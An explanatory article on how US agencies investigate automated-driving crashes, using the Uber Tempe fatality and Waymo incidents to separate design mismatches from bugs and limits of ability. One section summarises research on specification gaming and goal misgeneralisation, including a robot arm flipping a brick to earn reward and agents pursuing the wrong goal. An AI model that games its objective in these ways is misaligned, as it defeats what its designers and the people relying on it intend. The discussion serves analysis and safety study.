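# Automated-driving crash investigations and the gap between what systems were trained or designed to do and what their makers intended

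## How automated driving works and who investigates its crashes

In automated driving, sensors and software do some or all of the work of driving a car on public roads. The cars range from ordinary ones that can steer and hold their speed on a highway while the driver watches to taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. When these cars crash in the United States, two federal agencies may investigate. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can recommend changes but cannot order them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and oversees recalls.

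In some of the best-documented crashes, nothing had broken. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, NTSB investigators checked the brakes, lights, suspension and electrics and found no defect that could have affected the car's performance. The software had done roughly what its engineers had built it to do, but nobody at Uber wanted the result. In such a crash, the gap between what the software did and what its makers intended may have come from a component trained on examples, a rule or threshold set by hand, the numerical penalty the software assigned to one outcome relative to another, or an assumption about the person whose job was to watch the road. Finding the source takes some knowledge of how the software gets from a sensor reading to the brakes, and a fair amount of caution about the records.

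### From sensor to brake

The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes one system step by step. The steps are easiest to follow for a single object, such as a cyclist riding ahead in the car's lane.

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with a lidar unit on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. Lidar measures distance by timing a pulse of laser light out and back. The unit had a range of over 100 metres in every direction, and the radars reached 180 metres in their narrow long-range mode. Uber capped its Tempe tests at 45 mph, or about 20 metres a second. At that speed the car covers 100 metres in five seconds and 180 in nine, so it has only a few seconds to complete all the later steps before reaching a stationary object. A cyclist moving away from the car allows slightly more time.

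The software then combines the readings from the three kinds of sensor and classifies the object by giving it a label. Uber's system had four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, and "other" for anything unknown. Across the industry, companies use a trained neural network for this step more often than for any other. Engineers collect images and lidar scans in which people have marked the objects, and an optimisation program adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures the network's errors. A common loss for a single object is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. The quantity that training raises or lowers is called the training objective. People choose the list of labels that the network is trained to use.

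A single lidar scan gives an object's position but not its speed. The software calculates speed from the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, by dividing the change in position by the time elapsed. A cyclist who moves 0.4 metres in a tenth of a second is travelling at 4 metres a second. Readings are noisy, and engineers usually smooth them with hand-written filtering formulas, though some companies train networks to match each new reading to an object the software is already tracking. In Uber's car a priority scheme favoured some sensors over others and newer observations over older ones.

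The system then predicts where the object will go. Uber's software generated several possible paths for each object from its tracking history and a "goal" that depended on its label and location. For example, the software could give a cyclist in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. These goals look like design rules, meaning behaviour that engineers set directly. Many companies now train their predictors on recorded traffic instead, and combining the two approaches is common.

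The planner chooses the car's own path and speed. Uber's planner started from a route that the company had mapped in advance and kept adjusting it to stay clear of the predicted paths, making gradual changes where possible to keep the ride smooth. If the cyclist's predicted path met the car's, the planner would change speed or heading. Classic planners score many candidate paths using penalties that engineers have set by hand, then choose the path with the lowest total. Newer planners learn partly or wholly from human driving. The last step turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands. It is mostly ordinary control engineering, and engineers write it by hand, along with most emergency rules. Uber's rules defined an emergency by fixed limits on how hard and how suddenly the car would have to brake.

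That division between learned and hand-written steps is general industry practice, but a particular car may not follow it. The NTSB describes what detection, classification and path prediction did in Uber's system, but not which of them Uber had trained. Calling any of them learned is an inference, though a fairly safe one for classification. Some recent systems have no separate steps and instead use one large network that takes in camera images and outputs a path.

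### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5. US regulators use this scheme, and NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives the working definitions. A Level 1 feature helps with either steering or speed, but not both at once. A Level 2 system, or partial automation, helps with both, and the driver must stay fully engaged throughout. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the entire driving task in at least some conditions and counts as an automated driving system (ADS). At Level 3, a human must still be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, no one needs to be ready as long as the car stays within its limits, and at Level 5 there are no such limits. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds and weather they built the system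 for. Uber's domain in Tempe covered premapped routes by day or night, but not in heavy rain or snow.

Both an ADS and a partial system can have a person behind the wheel. A prototype counts as an ADS if its makers intend it to become one, with or without a safety operator on board, so Uber's test car was an ADS even though Uber paid someone to sit in the driver's seat and watch. Ford's BlueCruise is Level 2, even though it lets customers take their hands off the wheel. NTSB investigators describe such systems as resting on "an understanding that the driver performs the rest of the driving task" in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which covers two BlueCruise crashes that killed three people. The driver's part includes spotting hazards and noticing when the automation fails. A partial system that misses a stopped car may therefore be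 working within its specification, whereas an ADS that misses one inside its domain has failed at the driving task it is meant to perform.

### NTSB reports and dockets

The NTSB produces the most detailed crash records, but very few of them. The U.S. Code requires it to investigate every civil aircraft accident but only the highway accidents it selects. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, a list last updated in April 2026, includes two completed cases, Tempe and a 2017 crash in Las Vegas involving a low-speed shuttle on its first day of testing with passengers. Two more cases were open, both from January 2026 and involving Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In Austin, a Waymo car passed a school bus that was picking up pupils, and in Santa Monica, another hit a nine-year-old crossing the street in a school zone.

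When the NTSB investigates a crash, the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) allows its staff to enter property, take wreckage, copy records and subpoena testimony and evidence. If a company ignores a subpoena, the U.S. Code allows the NTSB to go to a federal district court, which can punish continued refusal as contempt. The NTSB can also hold hearings where witnesses testify under oath, and their testimony becomes part of the public record.

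Much of the work nonetheless involves the companies concerned. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the board has about 400 employees to cover some 2,000 aviation accidents a year and another 500 in rail, road, sea and pipeline transport. To manage this workload, it makes manufacturers and operators "parties" to an investigation in return for their expertise. Parties may not send their lawyers. They check the factual reports for accuracy before the board places them in a public docket, the file of evidence behind the final report. They take no part in the analysis but may submit their own findings for the board to consider.

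The arrangement is practical because an automated car's logs are usually in a proprietary format that the company's own engineers know best. It also means that the company whose product is being investigated often supplies the logs and explains what the entries mean. Investigators have some ways to check the company's account. In Tempe, for instance, the Volvo had factory-fitted recorders in addition to Uber's equipment.

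Companies can mark material as a trade secret, but the board may still publish it, after at least ten days' notice, if a key finding, a recommendation or the statement of cause depends on it. The public record typically includes a timeline, sometimes precise to hundredths of a second, of what the software detected, how it labelled the object and which thresholds applied. It hardly ever includes training data or loss functions. The Code of Federal Regulations lets investigators inspect any records for an investigation, whatever their date, so the law does not seem to be the obstacle. More likely, investigators stop once they have a cause they can act on, and the details of a network's training seldom lead to a recommendation.

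The NTSB determines the "probable cause" of a crash to help prevent future crashes, not to establish anyone's rights, liability or blame, and a federal statute keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. In the Tempe case, it named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and traced Uber's contributing failures to a poor safety culture. A court would have to decide for itself who should pay damages or who committed a crime.

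### NHTSA defect investigations and recalls

Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA can have cars taken off the road or repaired by their manufacturer if it finds a safety defect. It can order any person to file reports or answer specific questions, and manufacturers must tell it about safety defects in their vehicles. The manufacturer describes the defect and the remedy in a recall report, and NHTSA makes the information public. For an automated car, the remedy is often an over-the-air software update, so a recall need not involve a trip to the garage. Recall reports are a good source on what the car did wrong and when the fix went out, but a weaker one on what caused the fault, because the manufacturer writes the description and has little reason to explain how it trained or tuned the system.

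NHTSA does not yet have a standard for how automated cars should behave. Its top official, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview that the agency meant to finalise one before the end of President Trump's term, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The first step is to ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" a car should have and how to test them. Until the standard is finished, a defect case depends on the vaguer question of whether a design poses an unreasonable risk, and regulators may learn whether a fix has worked only by watching for the behaviour to return. For example, in November 2026 NHTSA was investigating whether a Waymo software fix was effective, after continued reports of the company's robotaxis illegally passing stopped school buses. The investigation covered nearly 2,900 vehicles, according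 to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

The broadest but least detailed record of crashes involving automation comes from the reports that NHTSA has required certain companies to file since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The current version of the order was issued in April 2025, took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gives the number of companies as 106 and projects roughly 3,700 Level 2 crash reports and 5,400 ADS crash reports a year.

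An NHTSA order requires a company to report certain crashes on public roads within five days of learning of them, if an ADS or a Level 2 system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The crash must also have involved a death, a hospital visit, an air bag deployment, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. An ADS crash also qualifies if a vehicle was towed away. Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or below that figure if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or hit another vehicle. Late, incomplete or untruthful reporting can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

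NHTSA publishes the reports largely as companies submit them, with personal details removed. Companies may also claim confidentiality for three fields: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written narrative. These are roughly the three fields an outsider would want to work out how a crash happened.

The totals also cannot be read as crash rates, because companies do not have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. In NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency warns readers against treating the counts as statistically representative. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data after a crash will learn of more crashes, and so report more, than one that waits for customers to complain. Robotaxi operators tend to receive such data, while makers of privately owned Level 2 cars tend to depend on complaints.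 The NTSB found that Ford's data collection programs did not transmit such basics as air bag deployment, and concluded that NHTSA's data on partial-automation crashes is "likely not comprehensive". No federal rule requires cars to record what their partial automation was doing, a gap that the board counts among the safety problems in the Ford cases.

The order also covers only crashes, which it defines by physical impact, so a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without causing a collision does not trigger a report. When commenters proposed changes in 2026, NHTSA declined to add near misses, citing the burden on industry, and declined to require independent verification, saying it would delay the reports. It kept the order in its current form and plans to write it into regulation. That choice seems defensible for what the agency describes as an early-warning system, but it leaves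 the reports a poor basis for claims about why a car's software did what it did.

### Reports that companies commission

Sometimes a company pays for an inquiry into itself. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023, and published the firm's report in January 2024 along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Private investigators cannot compel anyone to cooperate. They rely on what the client gives them, and the client decides how much to publish and what to redact. But a client that wants the inquiry to succeed can share internal messages and allow staff interviews that it might have fought a regulator over. If the NTSB is investigating the same crash and the company is a party to the investigation, the Code of Federal Regulations also requires the company to hand over the findings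 of any review of its own processes. The company may mark the legally privileged parts, and the NTSB then decides whether the investigation requires making them public.

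## Objective, rule and intent: what counts as a mismatch

In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then set off again before the lights went out. Waymo explained why in a recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users meant to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road.

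The local intent of a rule or component is what the engineers wanted that one piece to do, which here was to keep the car out of the way of buses. The overall purpose is what they wanted the whole car to do, which included staying put while children might be crossing. The feature acted in line with its local intent but defeated the overall purpose.

Three more terms describe what engineers give the system: training objective, design rule and proxy. The training objective for a network that predicts where a pedestrian will be in three seconds might be the average squared distance between the predicted and actual positions. A design rule might be to stay two seconds behind the car in front. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something the designers care about. For instance, passenger comfort is hard to measure, so engineers often limit jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.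 Passengers can still get sick on a winding road even when jerk is low.

### Five places where a gap can open

A learned component can do very well on its training objective and still fail at its purpose. Suppose that at a certain kind of kerb, half the pedestrians in the pedestrian predictor's training data stay where they are and half walk four metres into the road. If the network must output a single position, it gets the lowest average squared error by predicting two metres, a point where none of the pedestrians ended up. The average squared error there is 4 square metres, against 8 for predicting either real outcome. Engineers know this problem well, and many predictors now output several possible paths with a probability for each.

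A written rule can also work exactly as written and still be wrong for the situation. The school bus feature looks like a case of this, although Waymo did not state in its filing whether engineers wrote the feature by hand or had trained the new prediction method. Waymo changed the software so that the car would no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying still for a bus with flashing lights, which suggests that the original priorities were at fault. They may not have been the only cause, since most of the incidents that NHTSA is now reviewing happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

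Thresholds and penalties in driving software trade one harm for another. A car that brakes hard whenever it is 30% sure of an obstacle will often brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags, and some of the drivers behind will hit it. If it waits until it is 90% sure, it will hit more real obstacles. Uber's engineers made this kind of trade with action suppression, a rule that held back the Tempe car's braking for one second after it detected an emergency. Every setting allows some harm, so a bad outcome does not show that the setting was a mistake. There is a mismatch only if the designers misjudged the trade by their own standards, perhaps because they expected one of the errors to be much rarer than it was.

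Sometimes nobody has decided what the car should do. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and carried on into it. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles. As a stopgap, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This narrows the operational design domain but doesn't settle what a car should do if it meets deep water anyway. Waymo left the filing's field for the cause blank, so the engineers may never have considered floods on fast roads, or they may have considered them and set the threshold for stopping too high.

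The last place a mismatch can arise is in the designers' assumption about who will step in. Suppose the designers of a partially automated system expect a driver to respond to a warning within two seconds, but a driver looking at a phone takes six. At 65 mph, the car travels 116 metres in the extra four seconds. The software may have followed its specification throughout, and the error was in the designers' assumption about how quickly drivers respond.

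One crash can involve several of these categories. The school bus incidents required both a wrong prediction and a rule that gave that prediction too much weight.

### Bugs, faults and limits of ability

Software bugs, sensor faults and limits of ability do not count as mismatches here, because in each case the design called for the right behaviour. A software bug is a departure from what the engineers specified, as when a programmer confuses feet with metres. In a sensor fault, the hardware feeds the software bad readings. A limit of ability means that the system has the right objective but cannot achieve it, as when a car brakes as hard as its tyres allow and still hits the obstacle, or its classifier cannot recognise a pedestrian in thick fog.

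The line between a mismatch and a limit of ability is harder to draw for a neural network, which has no detailed specification to depart from. One reasonable test is whether more data or a larger network, trained on the same objective, would remove the error. If so, the error is a limit of ability. The pedestrian predictor's error would remain however much data it was trained on, because two metres is the best answer under the objective the engineers chose. For the school buses, wrongly classifying the car as blocking the bus was probably a limit of ability, while giving that classification priority over flashing red lights was the mismatch.

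### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

AI researchers have names for some of these gaps, but the terms apply only under fairly demanding conditions. Reward misspecification means that the reward or objective a system trains on fails to capture what its designers want. Specification gaming is behaviour that exploits such a flaw, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Specification gaming* (2020), defined as meeting the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red brick upside down instead.

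To show that a car's objective was misspecified, an investigator would need the objective itself and some evidence of what the designers wanted. To show specification gaming, the investigator would also need to find that the unwanted behaviour scored at least as well as the wanted behaviour, and that some process was searching for high scores. A fixed rule such as "stay two seconds behind the car ahead" can be a bad rule, but following it isn't specification gaming because it involves no search. A planner that searches for the path with the lowest total penalty could game its penalties, even if engineers wrote every penalty by hand.

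Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the objective is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a video game called CoinRun, where the only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, which left open whether the goal was defined by colour or shape. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

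The paper's formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path, written τ. In one, the agent is pursuing some reward R. In the other, it is a "device" d that follows a fixed policy without any aim:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the weight that the observer gives each possible reward or device before seeing the path. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average, which means the agent's path looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like an aimless routine.

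Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They looked for examples in which a system behaves well in training but badly in a new setting, visibly keeps its abilities there, and performs some non-trivial task almost perfectly. They do not require the system to have a "desire" or any internal representation of a goal. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe them. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a failure of ability rather than of goals.

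The difference affects what engineers should do next. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that giving an agent a better model of the world should make it less incompetent, but if it has learned the wrong goal, it may then pursue that goal more effectively. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the two flaws can also occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises badly from it.

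A public crash record can hardly ever support the label of goal misgeneralisation. An investigator would need the training objective, to show that it was correct, and the training data, to show what else had coincided with success. They would also need many runs under altered conditions, because a crash is a single run and several goals will usually fit it. Even with complete control of their agents, Langosco and colleagues needed extra experiments to show that the CoinRun agent was heading right and not towards the tall wall at the end of the level.

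### Two questions to ask of a crash

For most crashes, a simpler test is more useful. There is a mismatch if the system did what its rule or training called for, but the designers would have rejected that behaviour had they seen it beforehand. If they would have rejected the behaviour and the system departed from its design, the cause is a bug, a fault or a limit of ability. If they would have accepted the behaviour, there is no mismatch, however strongly other people object.

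"The behaviour" here has to mean the general pattern, including how often it occurs and what other problems avoiding it would cause. Any engineer shown a film of one particular collision would reject it, but might still keep a threshold that misses one hazard in a million and prevents a thousand rear-end crashes.

### The Santa Monica crash

The test is easy to apply to the school buses but harder to apply to a crash in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video from the car and a school camera. A Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and was driving away empty at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth, went round its front, and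 crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

Waymo gives its own account in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The company says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If these figures are right, the car shed about seven eighths of its kinetic energy in the space available, and there seems to be little to criticise in the braking, because physics limited how much more the car could slow.

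Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo's model begins its assessment too late. The model measures how well a driver responds once the conflict is visible, but not whether the driver should already have slowed down. Koopman's standard is a careful and competent human driver who adjusts to the risks in view, and a child stepping out between cars is an ordinary risk at school drop-off.

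Based on Waymo's own numbers, a slightly slower car would probably have avoided hitting the girl. Under constant braking, braking distance is proportional to the drop in the square of the speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units, so a car that began braking at the same spot from √253, or about 16 mph, would have stopped just as it reached her. From 15 mph, it would have stopped with about a tenth of the distance to spare. She was also crossing from the car's left and had nearly passed its front, so a slower car would have given her more time to get clear.

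That calculation is rough and depends on knowing where she stepped out. Had she appeared one metre closer, the car would have needed to be doing about 13 mph, assuming hard braking at 8 metres per second squared. No speed above walking pace protects against every child behind every parked car. In Waymo's favour, the car was also well below the 25 mph limit at the point of impact, and police told the Santa Monica Daily Press that the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard (*Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*).

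But the limit had been 15 mph until about 40 feet before the crash, which a car at 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds. A speed limit is a proxy for how much caution a stretch of road needs. The limit rose by 10 mph at that boundary, but the queue of parents and children continued past the sign. If there was a fault, it was most likely the car's speed.

Whether it was a mismatch depends on what Waymo wanted, and little is public about that. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that the company maintains the car behaved as expected. If that is true, the designers would have accepted the behaviour and there was no mismatch. Waymo and Koopman would then disagree about how carefully a car should drive past a school. The test cannot settle that disagreement because it compares a system with its designers' wishes and does not assess whether those wishes were good enough.

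In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened its investigation, NHTSA asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the hour, the school and the children nearby. NHTSA also expects to examine how Waymo intended its cars to behave in and around school zones, including whether they keep to posted limits. Waymo's intent could change the diagnosis. If the design called for a lower speed beside a queue at drop-off time, the car had a bug or failed to recognise the scene. If the design took account only of posted limits and the people already in view, it didn't specify what to do in this situation. If the planner weighed the school against the delay and settled on 17 mph, the thing to examine is the weight it gave to each.

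Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA had published a conclusion from its investigation by November 2026. The NTSB's account, released on 3 March, is still preliminary and gives no probable cause. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, on 28 January. The evaluation still had no outcome on 9 November, when Claims Journal carried a Reuters story mentioning it.

### Reading intent back into a design

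A sceptic could say that identifying a mismatch relies on hindsight. After a crash, everyone agrees that nobody wanted it, so "the designers would have rejected this" is true of nearly every crash. Companies also have reasons to describe their intentions selectively. A company will prefer to say that a feature had an unforeseen side effect if it faces a recall, and that the car performed as designed if it is defending its record.

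This objection is serious, and the best answer is to rely on evidence from before the event. There is quite a lot of it for the school buses. State traffic law already required drivers to stop. By Waymo's account, the fault appeared only with the August software, although the feature for keeping out of the way was older, so the cars had a record of doing better. Waymo's later conduct is weaker evidence. Its decision on 30 October to release a fix outside its normal schedule suggests that it did not want the behaviour, but the NTSB notes that NHTSA had opened an inquiry on 17 October, and a company under investigation has other reasons to hurry.

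For the Santa Monica crash, the public record contains no comparable evidence of what speed Waymo had wanted beside a school queue. Waymo's statement and Koopman's criticism both came after the crash. The objection is hardest to answer for situations that nobody specified, because the designers had formed no intention about them. Any claim about what they would have said is then a guess from their other choices, and it deserves less confidence than a requirement written down before the car was on the road.

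## Unstable classification: why the Uber test car did not foresee the pedestrian's path

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe when an Uber test car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The road was dry and had working street lights. Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat was looking down towards a phone.

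The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, and the software tracked her until the crash. But it did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. In the 4.4 seconds between, it located her roughly correctly but repeatedly mispredicted her path.

### From 5.6 seconds to 1.2 seconds

NTSB investigators reconstructed the sequence from the car's logs and a playback of sensor data that Uber supplied. The speeds in the table are the car's.

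| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
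| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

When the lidar first detected Herzberg, the software treated her as a new object with no tracking history, although the radar had already estimated her speed. For the next second it predicted that she would stay where she was. Once the "vehicle" label had lasted 0.3 seconds, the software predicted that she would travel up the left lane like a car. Then the label started switching, and the predicted path changed with it.

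At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, and the software had gone back to classifying her as an unknown object that would not move. The planner therefore found a path around her to the right, the direction she was walking. That path still appeared clear for the next two data points. At 1.2 seconds it no longer did, and the software detected an emergency. Uber's action suppression rule then withheld braking for one second.

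The car had lost about 1.6 mph by then, but only because it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction. The software had never predicted before the emergency that she would cross the road. Even in its last prediction, she was a cyclist riding ahead of the car in the same lane.

### The rules behind the predictions

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report in the public docket, describes the rules behind these predictions. The software normally used both an object's tracking history and its goal, but when the object's label changed, it dropped the history and used only the new label's goal. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay put and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians who weren't near a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still project their path from their observed speed, but only while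 it continually detected them as pedestrians.

The logs don't match these rules perfectly. When the system relabelled the pedestrian as a bicycle 1.2 seconds before impact, it immediately assigned the goal of travelling along the lane, as the rules require, but after the same relabelling at 2.6 seconds it treated her as static. The NTSB cautions that path prediction depended on many more factors than its timeline lists.

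The crosswalk rule received most of the press attention, partly because of a badly worded sentence in the docket report. The investigators wrote that the system had never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. Many journalists, including the self-driving-car writer Brad Templeton, concluded that Uber's software could recognise pedestrians only at crosswalks. Templeton corrected his account in *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality* (2019). The software could label someone a pedestrian anywhere, but it wouldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing in the middle of a block. Templeton argues that the missing goal played no role in the crash, because the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and that the real technical error was discarding the record of her past movements.

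He is right about the pedestrian rule, although the NTSB lists the missing goal among its reasons for the failed prediction. But the goals the software did assign probably mattered more than he allows. The "bicycle" label lasted from 2.6 seconds to 1.5 seconds, so for about a second no change of label would have made the software discard the pedestrian's history. At walking pace, she would have moved about a metre and a half sideways in that time, yet the log shows that the software still predicted she would travel along the left lane. The goal of following the lane seems to have outweighed a second of movement across it. If so, keeping her history might not have been enough to predict her path, because none of the labels she received carried a goal of crossing the road.

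### What a reset costs

A simplified example shows how much worse a prediction can be when software discards an object's history. Suppose an object is crossing the road at 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace, and is 3 metres from the edge of the car's lane. The software must predict where the object will be in three seconds. If it has kept the history, it can calculate the speed and predict that the object will move 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 metres, which puts it 1.2 metres inside the lane and gives the car three seconds to slow down.

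Now suppose the label has just changed and the software has discarded the object's earlier positions. With only one position, it cannot calculate the object's speed. If it treats the object as static, it predicts that the object will stay 3 metres outside the lane, so the car has no reason to brake.

The next scan doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the lidar scans ten times a second and each position can be wrong by up to 10 centimetres in either direction. Between two scans the object moves 14 centimetres, but the measured change could be anything from −6 to 34 centimetres. The estimated speed is therefore between −0.6 and 3.4 metres per second, which over three seconds gives anything from 1.8 metres backwards to 10.2 metres forwards. That range is useless for planning. After half a second of history, the predicted movement over three seconds has narrowed to between 3.0 and 5.4 metres.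 The lane is by then 2.3 metres away, so every prediction in that range puts the object inside it.

Uber's software changed Herzberg's label several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. Because the label changed every two- or three-tenths of a second, the software never had enough time to estimate her path.

This is why a car can be less able to avoid a pedestrian when its software switches between plausible labels than when it always uses the same wrong one. Suppose the software classified a woman pushing a bicycle across the road as a vehicle in every scan. A car moving sideways at walking pace is implausible, but the software would keep her tracking history, and a prediction based mainly on that history would put her in the lane. If the label instead alternated between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" with every scan, each label would be reasonable and half would be exactly right.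 But if every change erased the history, the software would never obtain her speed.

Ordinary training can fail to penalize this switching. The common loss from earlier, −log p summed over every scan, does not depend on the order of the scans, so a network that gets the first fifteen right and the next fifteen wrong has the same loss as one that alternates between right and wrong. Uber's training objective is not public, and it may have included something to discourage switching.

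*Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024) points out a similar weakness in two standard measures of detection and tracking, mAP and MOTA, which do not capture whether detections stay stable over time. The paper proposes a Stability Index that covers a detector's confidence and the position, size and heading it gives each object. Training a well-known detector to give consistent outputs for the same object at different moments raised its index for vehicles by 5.48 points to 86.00. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) describes a related problem in software that maps the road as the car drives. Some models with higher accuracy scores were less stable, and one occasionally detected nonexistent pedestrian crossings in single frames. Neither paper measured changes of label in a system like Uber's, but both show that a team could improve its system's test score without noticing that the outputs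 are unstable.

### Where the gap lay

The unstable labels came from the perception system, probably from a trained classifier. By the test in the previous section, this was a limit of ability, because Uber's engineers wanted the right label and the software could not reliably produce it.

The Uber car's developers had good reason to expect unstable classifications. *All Weather Perception* (2016), published two years before the crash, tested a lidar method for ground vehicles in which a single classification was right for only 51% of cars and 55% of people. To reach 95% confidence, the system had to track a consistently labelled car for 6 seconds or a consistently labelled person for 1.2 seconds. Labels can also change as a classifier's estimate of an object's size grows, as happened in *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025).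 The label that dominated each track was correct for 47 of 48 objects, and the researchers suggest giving the classifier more memory to keep labels from changing. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) records a similar problem in a Cruise car, which classified and tracked a pedestrian only intermittently in the last two seconds before hitting her in 2023.

The rule that discarded an object's history, by contrast, worked as written. It may have been meant to prevent absurd speed estimates. If software reclassifies a "car" as a bicycle, some of the earlier positions may belong to another object nearby, and combining them with the new ones could produce such an estimate. Starting afresh is sensible if label changes are rare and usually meaningful. When labels change back and forth, however, the same rule leaves the software with no information about how an object is moving, only because the object's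 type is uncertain. This undermines path prediction for exactly the objects that are hardest to classify, and it is difficult to believe that Uber's engineers would have accepted that had they seen it laid out.

Much the same goes for treating "other" objects as static. Not knowing what something is gives no grounds for expecting it to stay still.

The docket report notes that Uber had already planned various technical changes before the crash, but does not list them. If the history rule was among them, the engineers had recognised the flaw and were testing on public roads before fixing it; otherwise, they had probably missed it.

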